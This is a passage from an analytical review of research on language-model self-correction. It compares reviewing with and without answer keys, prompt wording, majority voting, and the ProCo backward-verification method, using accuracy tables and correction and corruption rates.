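Li provides some evidence of this. After measuring a single correction attempt, Li gave three models up to three rounds of checking and solving again, using only questions they had got wrong. GPT-3.5 corrected 27 percent of its errors in the single attempt and 68 percent over three rounds, while Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29 and 61 percent. The simple formula, which assumes constant rates, gives about 61 and 64 percent for three rounds, so it does fairly well for these two models. DeepSeek's chat model went from 17 to only 20 percent, although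 the formula gives 42 percent.

DeepSeek corrected 6 of its 30 errors (20 percent) in the first of the three rounds and then made no further progress. If it had kept correcting a fifth of the remaining errors, it would have fixed about five more in the second round and four more in the third. The sample is small, but a complete halt is unlikely at a constant correction rate. Li's explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors. Calculation errors made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 percent of DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned badly. The models classified their own errors, though, so this breakdown depends on how well they can diagnose them.

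Constant rates of correction and corruption can produce patterns that look like evidence of changing rates. On the reasoning tasks of *KOR-Bench* (2024), models improved mostly in the first two of up to five rounds. But gains also shrink in the example that starts at 40 percent errors, where the rates are constant and the rounds remove 9.0, 5.9 and 3.8 percentage points. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science questions, self-correction lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. Identical values of c and d could also cause this, because models start with more right answers on easy questions and so have more to spoil. To show that the rates change, an experimenter has to count corrections and corruptions separately for each round or type of question.

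Lee and colleagues measured how much DeepSeek-R1 corrected and how much it spoiled over five attempts at the RefineBench problems. From the first attempt to the second, the model corrected about 3 percent of what had been wrong and spoiled about 6 percent of what had been right. From the second to the third, the figures were about 14 and 43 percent. After that, very little changed. The model's written reasoning also shrank by 70 percent after the first attempt and contained far fewer checks. Whatever the cause, the rates from the first revision would not have helped predict those from the second.

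The other models' scores mostly stayed flat. The share of GPT-5's answers that met every requirement rose from 27.5 percent to 28.3, 29.2 and 29.5 percent, then fell to 29.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 29.5 to 31.3 percent, with almost no gain after the third attempt. These plateaus may not be fixed error rates, because the models could choose to stop revising and on average did so after three or four attempts, which explains why some of the scores are flat.

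The two-state model also assumes that all wrong answers are alike, whether they were wrong from the start or became wrong during a review. Reitich tested this assumption with two different steps in a row. First, Mistral revised its answers after seeing Llama 3.2's solutions, as in the paired audit. Then a third model, Qwen 2.5, checked the revised answers and replaced those it judged wrong. Reitich combined the rates of the two steps to predict the final accuracy, and compared this prediction with results on new problems.

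With one pair of rates per step, the prediction was 12 points too high for pairs of linear equations and 11 points too high for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these errors to about 2 and 6 points. The steps used different models, so this was not repeated self-revision. Still, the result suggests that the recurrence works best for a uniform set of questions, and that someone planning five rounds on a mixed set should measure all five.

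### When the wording stops changing

Text can also converge. A user who repeatedly asks for improvements will often notice that the new versions hardly differ from the old ones, and may take this to mean the answer is finished.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, tested repeated revision using GPT-5.5 with its separate reasoning switched off. They had the model edit 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine learning conference ten times each for clarity and style, with instructions to preserve every claim and number. To compare successive versions, they calculated the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one version into the other, and divided it by the length of the longer version.

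At temperature zero, the average distance fell from 0.059 in the first edit to 0.0003 in the last. Every abstract reached a point where an edit changed nothing, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94 percent did, after 4.7 rounds on average. The size of the edits at the default temperature closely followed an exponential curve that levelled off slightly above zero, so small changes of phrasing continued. Even at temperature zero, 8 percent of the abstracts changed in the final round after an earlier edit had left them unchanged, so the editing was not perfectly repeatable.

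As in the recurrence for errors, each round shrinks a distance by a roughly constant factor, but here the distance is between two versions of a text and does not measure accuracy. Wu, Xu and colleagues also had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the quality of three versions of ten abstracts. It preferred the final version every time and gave all versions, including the originals, full marks for technical fidelity. This supports repeated editing for style. Nobody asked GPT-5.5 to find a mistake in the research, so the result does not show whether repetition would expose one.

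*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) included tasks with right answers. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash worked on arithmetic, code, explanations and reflective writing in 144 sequences of ten rounds each. In half of the sequences the models received only their own previous output, and in the other half they also received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a factual lookup.

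Without a check, the average edit distance fell by 55 percent, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. It fell by 84 percent for Claude 3 Haiku and 37 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed the same or fell slightly. DeVilling's *Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, a plainer account of the experiment, reports that "wrong answers often persist; the loop just makes them tidier".

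Results from three small models are too little evidence for DeVilling's conclusion that this is a structural limit on self-correction. The instructions told the models to improve their answers without adding new information, which made rewording likely. The number of sequences that reached a plateau also depends on the edit-distance threshold. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 9 of 24 unchecked sequences at 0.05 and only 4 at 0.02. The outside check increased the amount of change by 28 percent, but new material in a prompt would probably change the text whether or not it made the answer more accurate. The useful finding is that edits became much smaller while accuracy did not improve.

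A model can also keep returning to the same answer because its error is stable. *False Fixed Points* (2025) examined this possibility in three open-weight models by measuring how sensitive their internal states were to disturbance. Confident wrong answers were not systematically more fragile than confident right ones. A rule that ends revision once the answer stops changing would accept both.

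## Tests of self-correction without the answer key

In their reasoning experiments, Kim and colleagues had used a stricter stopping rule, under which the model stopped revising once its answer matched the answer key. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues repeated those experiments on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and Shinn and colleagues' test on HotpotQA, with and without the answer key. They presented the final version of their paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. Much of the later research is a response to their result, which concerns models from 2023.

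### How the oracle label changes the result

An oracle label keeps d at zero, so κ cannot exceed one, regardless of how the prompt is worded. Any procedure that sometimes produces the right answer will then appear to reduce errors, even if it does so by luck.

Huang and colleagues calculated how many errors random guessing would fix on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options. Suppose a script uses the answer key to find each wrong answer and replaces it with a random pick from the options not yet tried. The first replacement has a one in four chance of being right and the second a one in three chance, so two rounds leave half of the errors (3/4 × 2/3) and four rounds leave none.

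After the models revised their answers for two rounds with the oracle label, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's errors remained, slightly fewer than guessing would have left. For GPT-4, 81 percent remained, far more than guessing would have left. A model may repeat its wrong answer, whereas a guess is always a new option.

Kim and colleagues had themselves reported that the model tended to find fault with right answers when it didn't have the key. Without the key, their loop only matched the accuracy of the first answers on half of their benchmarks and fell below it on the others. They put those results in an appendix, and the main tables give the scores obtained with the key.

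### Results without the oracle label

Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions and the 100 HotpotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues had used. To save money, they tested GPT-4 on random samples of 200 questions from each of the first two sets and 100 from HotpotQA. They mostly kept the original review prompts, set the temperature to 1 and allowed two rounds of revision. The table gives accuracy in percent, with κ for the first round without the label.

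| Model and questions | First answers | One round, no label | κ | Two rounds, no label | Up to two rounds with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 1.03 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 2.56 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 1.01 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 1.89 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 1.14 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
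| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 1.00 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Self-correction raised every score when it used the correct-answer labels, but without them every score ended lower than it started. On GSM8K, one round without the labels reduced the accuracy of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, from 62.0 to 43.5 percent. Its error rate rose by a factor (κ) of 1.49, which is lower than GPT-4's 1.89 even though Llama 2's accuracy fell much more.

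GPT-3.5's drop on CommonsenseQA is too large to be sampling noise. The model started with 925 right answers and had a net loss of about 460, so the review must have turned at least about half of the 925 into wrong answers. One question asked what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword would result in, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound". In its review, it switched to "competition" on the grounds that fencers use blunted swords. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this benchmark are often related to the question, which gives a model prompted to find problems something plausible to switch to.

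On GSM8K, by contrast, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time over the two rounds. After the first round, it had only about ten fewer right answers out of 1,319 questions, so review seems to have made almost no difference there.

GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, was a partial exception. It lost accuracy in the first round and regained only some of it in the second. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also regained a little on CommonsenseQA, but GPT-4's recovery was a single question.

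The version of a model can affect the result of a self-correction test as much as the choice of model. Huang and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 because the March version almost always judged its first answer correct. The same experiment on the March version would probably have shown neither harm nor benefit.

### What GPT-4's totals leave out

GPT-4's κ of 1.89 comes from 200 questions, of which it answered 191 correctly before the review and 183 after it. Reitich used these totals to calculate how many answers the review could have corrected or corrupted. The review must have corrupted eight more answers than it corrected. Because only nine answers were wrong at first, the review corrected between zero and nine and corrupted between eight and 17. The corruption rate is therefore between 4.2 and 8.9 percent, but the correction rate could be anything from zero to 100 percent.

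In the run with the oracle label, the number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195. The procedure could not corrupt any correct answers, so it made exactly four corrections. If the run without the label began with the same nine wrong answers, one round of review probably corrected about four of them at most, which would mean it corrupted between eight and about twelve correct answers.

The missing counts affect how much a sample of 200 can prove. A net loss of eight answers could mean eight corruptions and no corrections, or seventeen corruptions and nine corrections. If a review were as likely to correct an answer as to corrupt one, chance would produce a split as lopsided as the first less than 1 percent of the time, and one as lopsided as the second about 17 percent of the time. The experiment would therefore have been more convincing if the changes for GPT-4 had been reported separately.

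### Other wordings of the review prompt

Huang and colleagues tried three alternatives to the "find problems" wording, which may have caused the losses, and none raised accuracy. One was the even-handed prompt that begins by assuming the answer could be either correct or incorrect. GPT-3.5's first answers scored 75.9 percent on GSM8K. With "Review your previous answer and determine whether it's correct", it scored 75.5 after one round and 75.4 after two. With "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", it scored 75.4 and then 74.4.

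"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" accepts that some prompt might improve scores on a particular benchmark, but argues that searching for one would no longer test intrinsic self-correction. The person searching needs to know which answers are right, and that knowledge influences the prompt. The same effort could also go into improving the first prompt, without adding model calls for each question.

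Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in a paper whose title, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, contradicts Huang and colleagues directly. They blamed two features of the earlier experiment: the biased prompt and the temperature of 1. They set the temperature to zero and compared three sets of prompts on six benchmarks. The first was the original "find problems" set. The second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. The third avoided both words and asked the model to verify whether its response "provides the most appropriate answer", then to answer the original question again. These are their average accuracies in percent, with the κ they imply:

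| Model | First answers | "Find problems" | κ | Neutral prompt | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.09 | 80.52 | 1.79 | 89.65 | 0.95 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.84 | 69.07 | 1.23 | 75.93 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.79 | 62.10 | 1.45 | 74.76 | 0.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.15 | 55.97 | 0.98 | 56.06 | 0.98 |

The wording clearly mattered. With GPT-4-Turbo, even the second set, which sounds fair to a human reader, lowered the average to 86.66 percent.

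Temperature explains less. On 200 GSM8K questions, the "find problems" prompt lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 94.5 to 89.5 percent at temperature zero, a drop similar to the one Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-4 at temperature 1. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's results barely depended on temperature, although GPT-3.5's got worse as the temperature rose.

The results with the neutral prompt are good evidence that the original prompt exaggerated the harm, but weaker evidence that models can correct themselves. The neutral prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K from 94.5 to 95.0 percent, or one more right answer out of 200. GPT-3.5's gain on CommonsenseQA, from 75.92 to 76.00 percent, is also a single question. Liu and colleagues report that the average gains for all four models are statistically significant, but they are about one percentage point or less and require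 three calls instead of one.

A neutral review prompt can still lower accuracy. Zhang gave 11 open-weight models five review prompts on the same first answers to BoolQ's reading questions. Average accuracy fell with all five prompts, though it fell least with the neutral one.

### The same contrast in 2026

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared first answers, self-reflection and revision guided by an oracle on MalAlgoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and averaged the results over ten runs. In all four comparisons, self-reflection lowered accuracy and the oracle raised it. In one, accuracy fell from 75.0 to 74.1 percent with self-reflection and rose to 77.6 percent with the oracle. κ for self-reflection ranged from 1.04 to 1.13, so self-reflection did much less damage here than it did to GPT-4 on GSM8K.

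The results of those experiments also look weak compared with guessing. A random pick from the remaining options would have corrected a third of the wrong answers. With the oracle's guidance, self-correction fixed about 17 percent in two of the comparisons and 37 percent in another. Knowing that an answer was wrong therefore helped little when the model could not work out the right one.

Revision lowers accuracy in many newer models, but far from all. In Zhang's tests, accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K, where all of Huang and colleagues' models had lost accuracy.

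### Comparison at equal cost

A review that reduces errors may still be a poor use of the extra calls. Huang and colleagues made this point with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticize one another's answers before answering again. Earlier research had reported large gains from debate, and Huang and colleagues reproduced those gains on the full GSM8K test set with three copies of GPT-3.5. They then compared debate with a plain majority vote over the same number of responses.

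| Method | Responses | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7% |
| Majority vote | 3 | 82.5% |
| Debate, one round | 6 | 83.2% |
| Majority vote | 6 | 85.3% |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0% |
| Majority vote | 9 | 88.2% |

Two rounds of debate reduced the error rate from 23.3 percent for single answers to 17.0 percent, a κ of 0.73. But a vote over nine independent answers, the same number of responses as the debate used, had a κ of 0.51. The second round of debate did not improve accuracy, while three more independent answers raised the vote's accuracy by almost three percentage points.

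Huang and colleagues conclude that a debate between copies of a model works mainly as an informal vote, because the copies see several answers and tend to agree on one. They attribute the gains to having several answers to choose from rather than to the copies' criticism of each other.

The same reasoning applies to an ordinary review. With three calls, GPT-3.5 scored 75.1 percent on GSM8K using review and 82.5 percent using a vote. The two experiments used different versions of GPT-3.5, but their starting accuracies were within one percentage point, so the difference in version can't explain much of the gap.

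Even with the same number of calls, review can cost more than voting because its prompts are longer, since they also contain the earlier answer and critique. Counting this extra cost makes the comparison less favorable to review. However, voting needs short answers that a script can match, such as numbers or letters, so it doesn't help someone who wants a better essay. GSM8K is close to the ideal case for voting because its answers are numbers.

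### Weak first prompts

Revision can also look effective because the first prompt left out an instruction, which made the first answer worse than it had to be. CommonGen-Hard, a task in *Self-Refine*, gives the model 20 to 30 words, such as "vest", "piano", "priest" and "winter", and asks for a sentence that uses them. The score is the percentage of the words that appear. Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 percent. But their first prompt never told the model to use every word, while their feedback prompt asked which words were missing.

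Huang and colleagues reran the task with GPT-3.5. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. They then wrote a new first prompt that asked for a paragraph including all of the words, and they did not test variants of it. Answers from this prompt scored 81.8 percent with a single call, about 20 points more than seven calls had achieved with the old prompts. Applying the original revision procedure to these answers lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

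If each word counts as one item, revision had a κ of 0.83 after the weak prompt and 1.37 after the strong one. The strong prompt had an unfair advantage too, because it is easier to fit 30 words into a paragraph than into a sentence. That may explain part of the jump to 81.8, but not the fall that followed.

Kamoi and colleagues found the same flaw elsewhere. Some of the initial prompts in *Self-Refine* contained instructions or worked examples that did not fit the task, including examples with wrong labels, while the revision prompts were sound. In research on making text less offensive, experimenters often asked for inoffensive text only at the revision stage. A better second answer obtained this way is still useful to the user, but the improvement comes from clearer instructions, which the user could have given at the start.

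### Critiques of several answers at once

In the experiments described so far, a model reviewed one answer at a time, and a second request to look for problems may suggest that the first revision was wrong. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, tried to remove this hint. GPT-3.5 answered each question four times independently and wrote a critique of each answer. It then saw all four answers with their critiques and gave a final answer. In a control condition, it saw the four answers without critiques, so the difference between the two conditions measures what the critiques added.

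Adding critiques raised the score on TruthfulQA but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and its scoring compares the wording of an answer with that of true and false reference answers. On one of the two measures, the score was 66.8 for a single answer, 60.7 with four answers and 72.8 with four answers and their critiques. On HotpotQA, where the prompt included the relevant text from Wikipedia, the authors checked 1,000 answers by hand. Accuracy was 80.3 percent for a single answer, 80.8 with four answers and 76.2 with critiques. That gives a κ of 1.21 with critiques and 0.97 without. A small version of Llama 2 showed the same pattern.

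Li and colleagues then sorted the HotpotQA questions by human-rated difficulty and by how many of the model's own answers were right. Critiques mostly helped when few of the answers were right and hurt when most were. To get enough wrong answers to easy questions, they ran a second version with ten answers, some of which the model had written after reading a subtly altered text. In that version, critiques stopped helping once about 20 percent of the answers were right for easy questions, 30 percent for medium and 50 percent for hard.

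This fits the break-even condition, under which revision is harder to justify when starting accuracy is high. But part of the pattern is unavoidable, because changing answers can only help when all of them are wrong and can only hurt when all of them are right. The shift in the turning point with difficulty is more informative, because starting accuracy alone does not explain it.

The critiques also made the model's final answer depart more often from the majority of its earlier answers, which it usually matched without them. This lowered accuracy when the majority was right. Li and colleagues call this more sophisticated decision-making, but on HotpotQA it did worse than simply taking the majority answer.

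They also tested the more usual procedure, in which the model sees its earlier answers before writing the next one. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 80.2 to 71.9 percent with critiques and to 69.7 percent without them. Li and colleagues saw no significant difference between the two procedures, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. In this test, most of the drop came from answering again after seeing an earlier answer, and the critiques slightly reduced it.

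They advise using self-reflection when the first answers are unreliable, particularly on hard questions, but a user rarely knows when that is. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to rate its understanding from −5 to 5, it usually gave itself a 4 or 5, both on 20 questions it had got right ten times out of ten and on 20 it had got wrong every time. They suggest checking whether repeated answers agree, which needs no answer key but fails if the model makes the same mistake each time.

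### What Kamoi and colleagues found across the literature

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research up to May 2024 and concluded that no major study had shown a prompted model correcting its own answers in general tasks under fair conditions. The positive results had mostly relied on an answer key or on weak first prompts. Models could usually improve an answer when they received reliable feedback, so Kamoi and colleagues identified producing that feedback as the bottleneck. Many studies had not compared self-correction with a vote among several answers or a similar method, so it was still unclear whether self-correction beat other uses of the same computing power.

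The survey makes an exception for tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. In some of these tasks, the answer has parts that can be checked separately. If a model has to name politicians who were born in New York, it can check each name with a separate question, and an error in one name need not affect the check on another. In other tasks, anyone can quickly verify that the answer meets a condition, as in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.

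Kamoi and colleagues include writing a sentence with specified words among these easy-to-check cases. Yet on this task, revision lowered the score from 81.8 to 75.1 percent when the first prompt was good. A missing word is easy to spot, but a model that rewrites the text to add it can lose others. Easy checking can raise the correction rate, but the corruption rate still depends on what the model does to the parts that were already right.

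The survey also criticizes the negative results, because most studies of intrinsic self-correction had used simple review prompts and so cannot rule out that better ones would work. Under its checklist, researchers who report a failure should also test strong review prompts. Suggested improvements include judging an answer against written criteria, breaking it into parts, and generating new questions from it to check whether the replies are consistent with it. In 2024, Zhenyu Wu and colleagues tested this kind of idea by comparing a plain review prompt with a structured check.

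## Wu et al. (2024): a plain review prompt against a structured check

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, compared two ways for a model to check its own answer. The first was a plain review prompt in the style of Kim and colleagues, "Review previous answer and find mistakes". The second was Progressive Correction (ProCo), in which the model works backwards from its answer to information given in the question. With GPT-3.5, the review prompt increased errors on five of eight sets of questions, while ProCo reduced errors on all eight.

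Wu and colleagues conclude that models can correct themselves without outside feedback, as long as the prompts are carefully built around verifying the answer. Because the plain prompt failed, the paper is easy to cite for the opposite view. *Failure makes the agent stronger* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites it as having found that a model relying only on itself often misses subtle errors. The results for the plain prompt are consistent with that, but this prompt was only the baseline.

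### How ProCo works

Wu and colleagues introduce their method, ProCo, with the question of who plays Skylar on the television series *Lab Rats: Elite Force*. The model outputs "Paris Berelc" and then identifies what they call the key condition, the part of the question that matters most for solving it, which here is "Skylar". ProCo replaces this name with X to form a new question: if the answer to "Who plays X?" is Paris Berelc, what is X? The model outputs "Skylar Storm", the character's full name. This agrees with the original question, so ProCo keeps "Paris Berelc" as the answer.

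One of their arithmetic examples shows what happens when the two disagree. Jean is two years older than Mark, and two years ago Mark was five years older than half Jan's age. If Jan is 30, how old is Jean? Two years ago Jan was 28, so Mark was 14 + 5 = 19. Mark is now 21 and Jean is 23.

The model's first answer was 19. ProCo replaced the 5 in the question with X, told the model to suppose that the answer was 19, and asked for X. The model replied 2 instead of 5, so ProCo asked the original question again, adding that the answer was likely not 19. The model then answered 23. Working backwards from 23 gave 5, so the loop ended.

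The first backward solution was also wrong, since X should have been 1 if Jean were 19. The error made no difference, because ProCo would have asked again after any number other than 5.

For each new attempt, the model receives a list of all the answers that have failed so far. The loop stops when an answer passes, when the model gives the same answer twice in a row, or after a maximum number of rounds (three in the main experiments).

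ProCo finds and compares the key condition differently depending on the type of question. For arithmetic, a small separate language model finds the sentence closest in meaning to the final question, and a script takes a number from that sentence, at random if there are several. The recovered number must equal the original. For other questions, the model chooses the key condition itself and later judges whether the recovered word or name could also be right.

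### Why working backwards gives new evidence

A plain review prompt gives the model nothing to compare its answer with except its own further reasoning. ProCo masks a number in the original problem and asks the model to find it, so the correct answer to that question is already known.

Working backwards also changes the calculation, so a mistake that is easy to make in one direction may not be in the other. In another example, a man spends 3,500 rupees a month and saves 12.5 percent of his income, which makes his income 4,000 rupees. The model instead added 12.5 percent of his spending to his spending and got 3,937.50. When it worked backwards from that figure, it took 12.5 percent of the income and found that he would spend about 3,445 rupees, not 3,500. Someone rereading the first solution could easily accept it because its arithmetic is correct.

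Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, give an example in which this kind of check overrules a majority vote. The problem is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The model answered 23 in 24 of 40 samples and gave the correct answer, 21, in only 16. The researchers then hid the total and had the model work it out from each candidate answer, ten times each. It got 69 every time from 21 and 75 every time from 23.

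The evidence is usually weaker than that. Jiang and colleagues found that, across six sets of mathematical questions, models recovered the masked number about twice as often from a right answer as from a wrong one. A successful recovery roughly doubles the odds that the answer is right. If 79 percent of all answers are right, about 88 percent of those that pass the check would be right. The twofold difference is an average that includes masked numbers that don't affect the answer, so masking a well-chosen number should give stronger evidence.

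### When the check misleads

A backward question can have several right answers. The model correctly answered that B. Traven wrote *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre*. When ProCo masked the title, the model filled in *The Death Ship*, another of Traven's books. Requiring an exact match with the masked title would have marked the correct author as wrong, so Wu and colleagues let the model judge whether a different reply is also acceptable.

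The opposite error is harder to prevent. In an example that also used web search, the question was which high school Harper Lee attended, and the key condition was the word "highschool". The model correctly answered "Monroe County High School" and then recovered "high school" as the masked part. But any high school's name would have passed, so the check provided almost no evidence that the answer was correct.

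The model can also misread the problem the same way in both directions. In the problem about Jean, suppose it halves Jan's current age instead of Jan's age two years ago, as it did in its first backward solution. Working forwards, it would get 15 + 5 = 20 for Mark's age two years ago and 24 for Jean's age now. Working backwards from 24, it would get X = 5, so the wrong answer would pass the check. The right answer, 23, would fail because it would give X = 4.

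Some numbers cannot be recovered from the answer. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, describe a problem in which Dana works 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and the question is how much she earns at the weekend. Her Friday hours don't affect the answer, so nobody could work them out from it. All three numbers are in one sentence, and if ProCo masked one of them at random, it would mask the Friday hours a third of the time.

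Even a suitable backward question may be harder than the original. *Fill in the Blank* (2023) reports a significant drop in accuracy on several datasets when models have to solve word problems backwards. A mistake in the backward solution rarely produces the masked number, so these mistakes mostly make correct answers fail the check. The next prompt then includes a hint that the correct answer is likely wrong. Because the loop ends when the model repeats its answer, a correct answer has some protection, but only if the model gives it again despite the hint.

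### Results on eight sets of questions

AQuA consists of multiple-choice mathematics questions. TriviaQA comes from quiz websites, Natural Questions from real Google searches, and WebQuestions from Google's search suggestions. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent. Here κ compares the errors in the final answers with those in the first answers, so it can cover several rounds.

| Questions | First answers | Plain review | κ | ProCo | κ |
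|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.1 | 1.16 | 87.1 | 0.60 |
| AQuA | 51.3 | 48.7 | 1.05 | 65.2 | 0.71 |
| MATH | 37.9 | 27.6 | 1.17 | 41.5 | 0.94 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.9 | 65.9 | 1.26 | 75.5 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA | 69.2 | 71.3 | 0.93 | 78.7 | 0.69 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3 | 40.1 | 1.00 | 48.0 | 0.87 |
| WebQuestions | 38.2 | 39.2 | 0.98 | 47.0 | 0.86 |
| HotpotQA | 28.0 | 29.0 | 0.99 | 33.0 | 0.93 |

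The abstract reports average gains over plain review of 14.1 points in arithmetic, 6.8 on factual questions and 9.6 on CommonsenseQA. But plain review had often made the answers worse. Compared with the first answers, ProCo gained 8.7, 7.8 and 2.6 points, respectively. Most of the 9.6-point gain on CommonsenseQA therefore comes from avoiding the harm done by plain review.

Plain review helped slightly on three of the four factual sets. The HotpotQA scores are all whole numbers, which suggests a sample of 100 questions, so the gain there is probably a single answer. But plain review also helped Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, on all four factual sets, raising its TriviaQA accuracy from 66.7 to 71.3 percent. On CommonsenseQA, plain review lowered Mixtral's accuracy from 68.4 to 49.8 percent, a κ of 1.59, while ProCo raised it from 68.4 to 72.7 percent.

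Starting accuracy can't explain why plain review had such different effects on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, because both models started with similar accuracy on the two sets. Part of the reason may be the plausible wrong options in CommonsenseQA, which Huang and colleagues blamed for GPT-3.5's losses. Scoring may also matter, because an answer to a factual question counts as right only if it matches an accepted wording, so a review that only rephrases an answer can appear to correct it.

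Over five rounds of plain review on WebQuestions, GPT-3.5's score went from 38.2 percent to 38.7, 38.6, 39.2, 38.5 and 38.0. With ProCo, it rose to 42.6, 44.3, 47.0 and 47.2 percent in the first four rounds and stayed at 47.2 in the fifth. ProCo also used fewer tokens per question over the five rounds (1,368, compared with 3,446 for plain review) because it does no more work on answers that pass the check.

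Wu and colleagues also tested Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes and answers several questions about its first answer before revising it. This raised GPT-3.5's score on TriviaQA to 76.4 percent, between the scores for plain review and ProCo, and left its CommonsenseQA score almost unchanged at 73.1 percent. Chain-of-Verification therefore did better than the plain prompt, as ProCo did, but it used the most tokens of the three on WebQuestions, at 4,153 per question.

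### Fewer spoiled answers

Wu and colleagues also report how often three rounds of correction changed GPT-3.5's answers on GSM8K. Plain review made right answers wrong 9.1 percent of the time and wrong answers right 7.6 percent of the time. For ProCo, the figures were 2.5 and 8.2 percent.

It is unclear what these are percentages of. If they are shares of all questions, final accuracy should be 77.1 percent with plain review and 84.3 percent with ProCo. If they are shares of the initially right and initially wrong answers, it should be 73.1 and 78.4 percent. The accuracy table lists 75.1 and 87.1 percent, which match neither reading. The model sampled its answers at temperature 0.7, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs.

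On both readings, the two procedures corrected about the same number of wrong answers and differed mainly in how many right answers they made wrong. If the figures are shares of all questions, the correction rate was 36 percent for plain review and 38 percent for ProCo, and the corruption rates were 12 and 3 percent. κ would then be 1.07 for plain review and 0.73 for ProCo, and more than nine-tenths of the difference would come from ProCo making fewer right answers wrong.

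This is plausible because ProCo stops revising an answer once it passes its check, while plain review can change any answer. But if the accuracy table is right and the counts are wrong, ProCo may also have corrected more answers than were counted.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

The GPT-4 results are unreliable. Wu and colleagues report GPT-4's scores on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA for first answers and for plain review. All six scores are identical to those Huang and colleagues had already published for first answers and one round of review, even though Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 in August 2023 and Wu and colleagues name a version from January 2024.

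The samples don't match either. The earlier paper used 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, so its scores on them had to be multiples of 0.5 percent. ProCo's scores of 97.6 and 86.7 percent are not, so they must come from different sets of questions. Wu and colleagues most likely copied the baseline from the earlier paper and ran only the new methods themselves. If so, the apparent κ of 0.53 for ProCo on GSM8K is calculated from scores on different questions and from different versions of the model.

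One GPT-3.5 result may also be copied. Wu et al. report 75.1 percent for plain review on GSM8K, the same score Huang and colleagues measured after one round, but Huang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 started at 75.9 percent, not 78.6. If the score was copied, the κ of 1.16 is too high, and the 1.03 from Huang and colleagues' results is a better estimate. The match could be a coincidence, since the two papers' GPT-3.5 scores on CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA differ.

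The baseline was also weak. Liu and colleagues had shown that more neutral wording removes most of the damage, so a neutral prompt would have been a better test of whether the backward check adds anything. Unlike plain review, ProCo checks backwards, leaves passing answers alone and lists the failed ones. The experiments compare whole procedures, so it is impossible to tell how much each of these differences contributed.

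Wu and colleagues also compared ProCo with a method that uses similar compute, a majority vote among three answers, on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. ProCo was more accurate on both and used fewer tokens. This is better evidence for ProCo than its lead over plain review, because voting normally improves accuracy.

The method suits a narrow range of tasks. The problems averaged 52.3 words, all were in English, and most answers were a number or a name. An essay or a long program rarely has one fact that a model could mask and recover. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B are also old, and a newer model that makes few mistakes on GSM8K has much less to gain.

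### Related checks and attempts to reproduce them

*Get an A in Math* (2023), an earlier paper by Zhenyu Wu, Meng Jiang and Chao Shen, had already checked answers to mathematical word problems by substituting them back into the problem. Before that, Weng and colleagues introduced a method that samples five answers, masks the numbers in the question one at a time, and has the model use each answer to try to recover them, ten times per answer. The method selects the answer that led to the most successful recoveries. It never revises an answer, so it can't help when all five are wrong.

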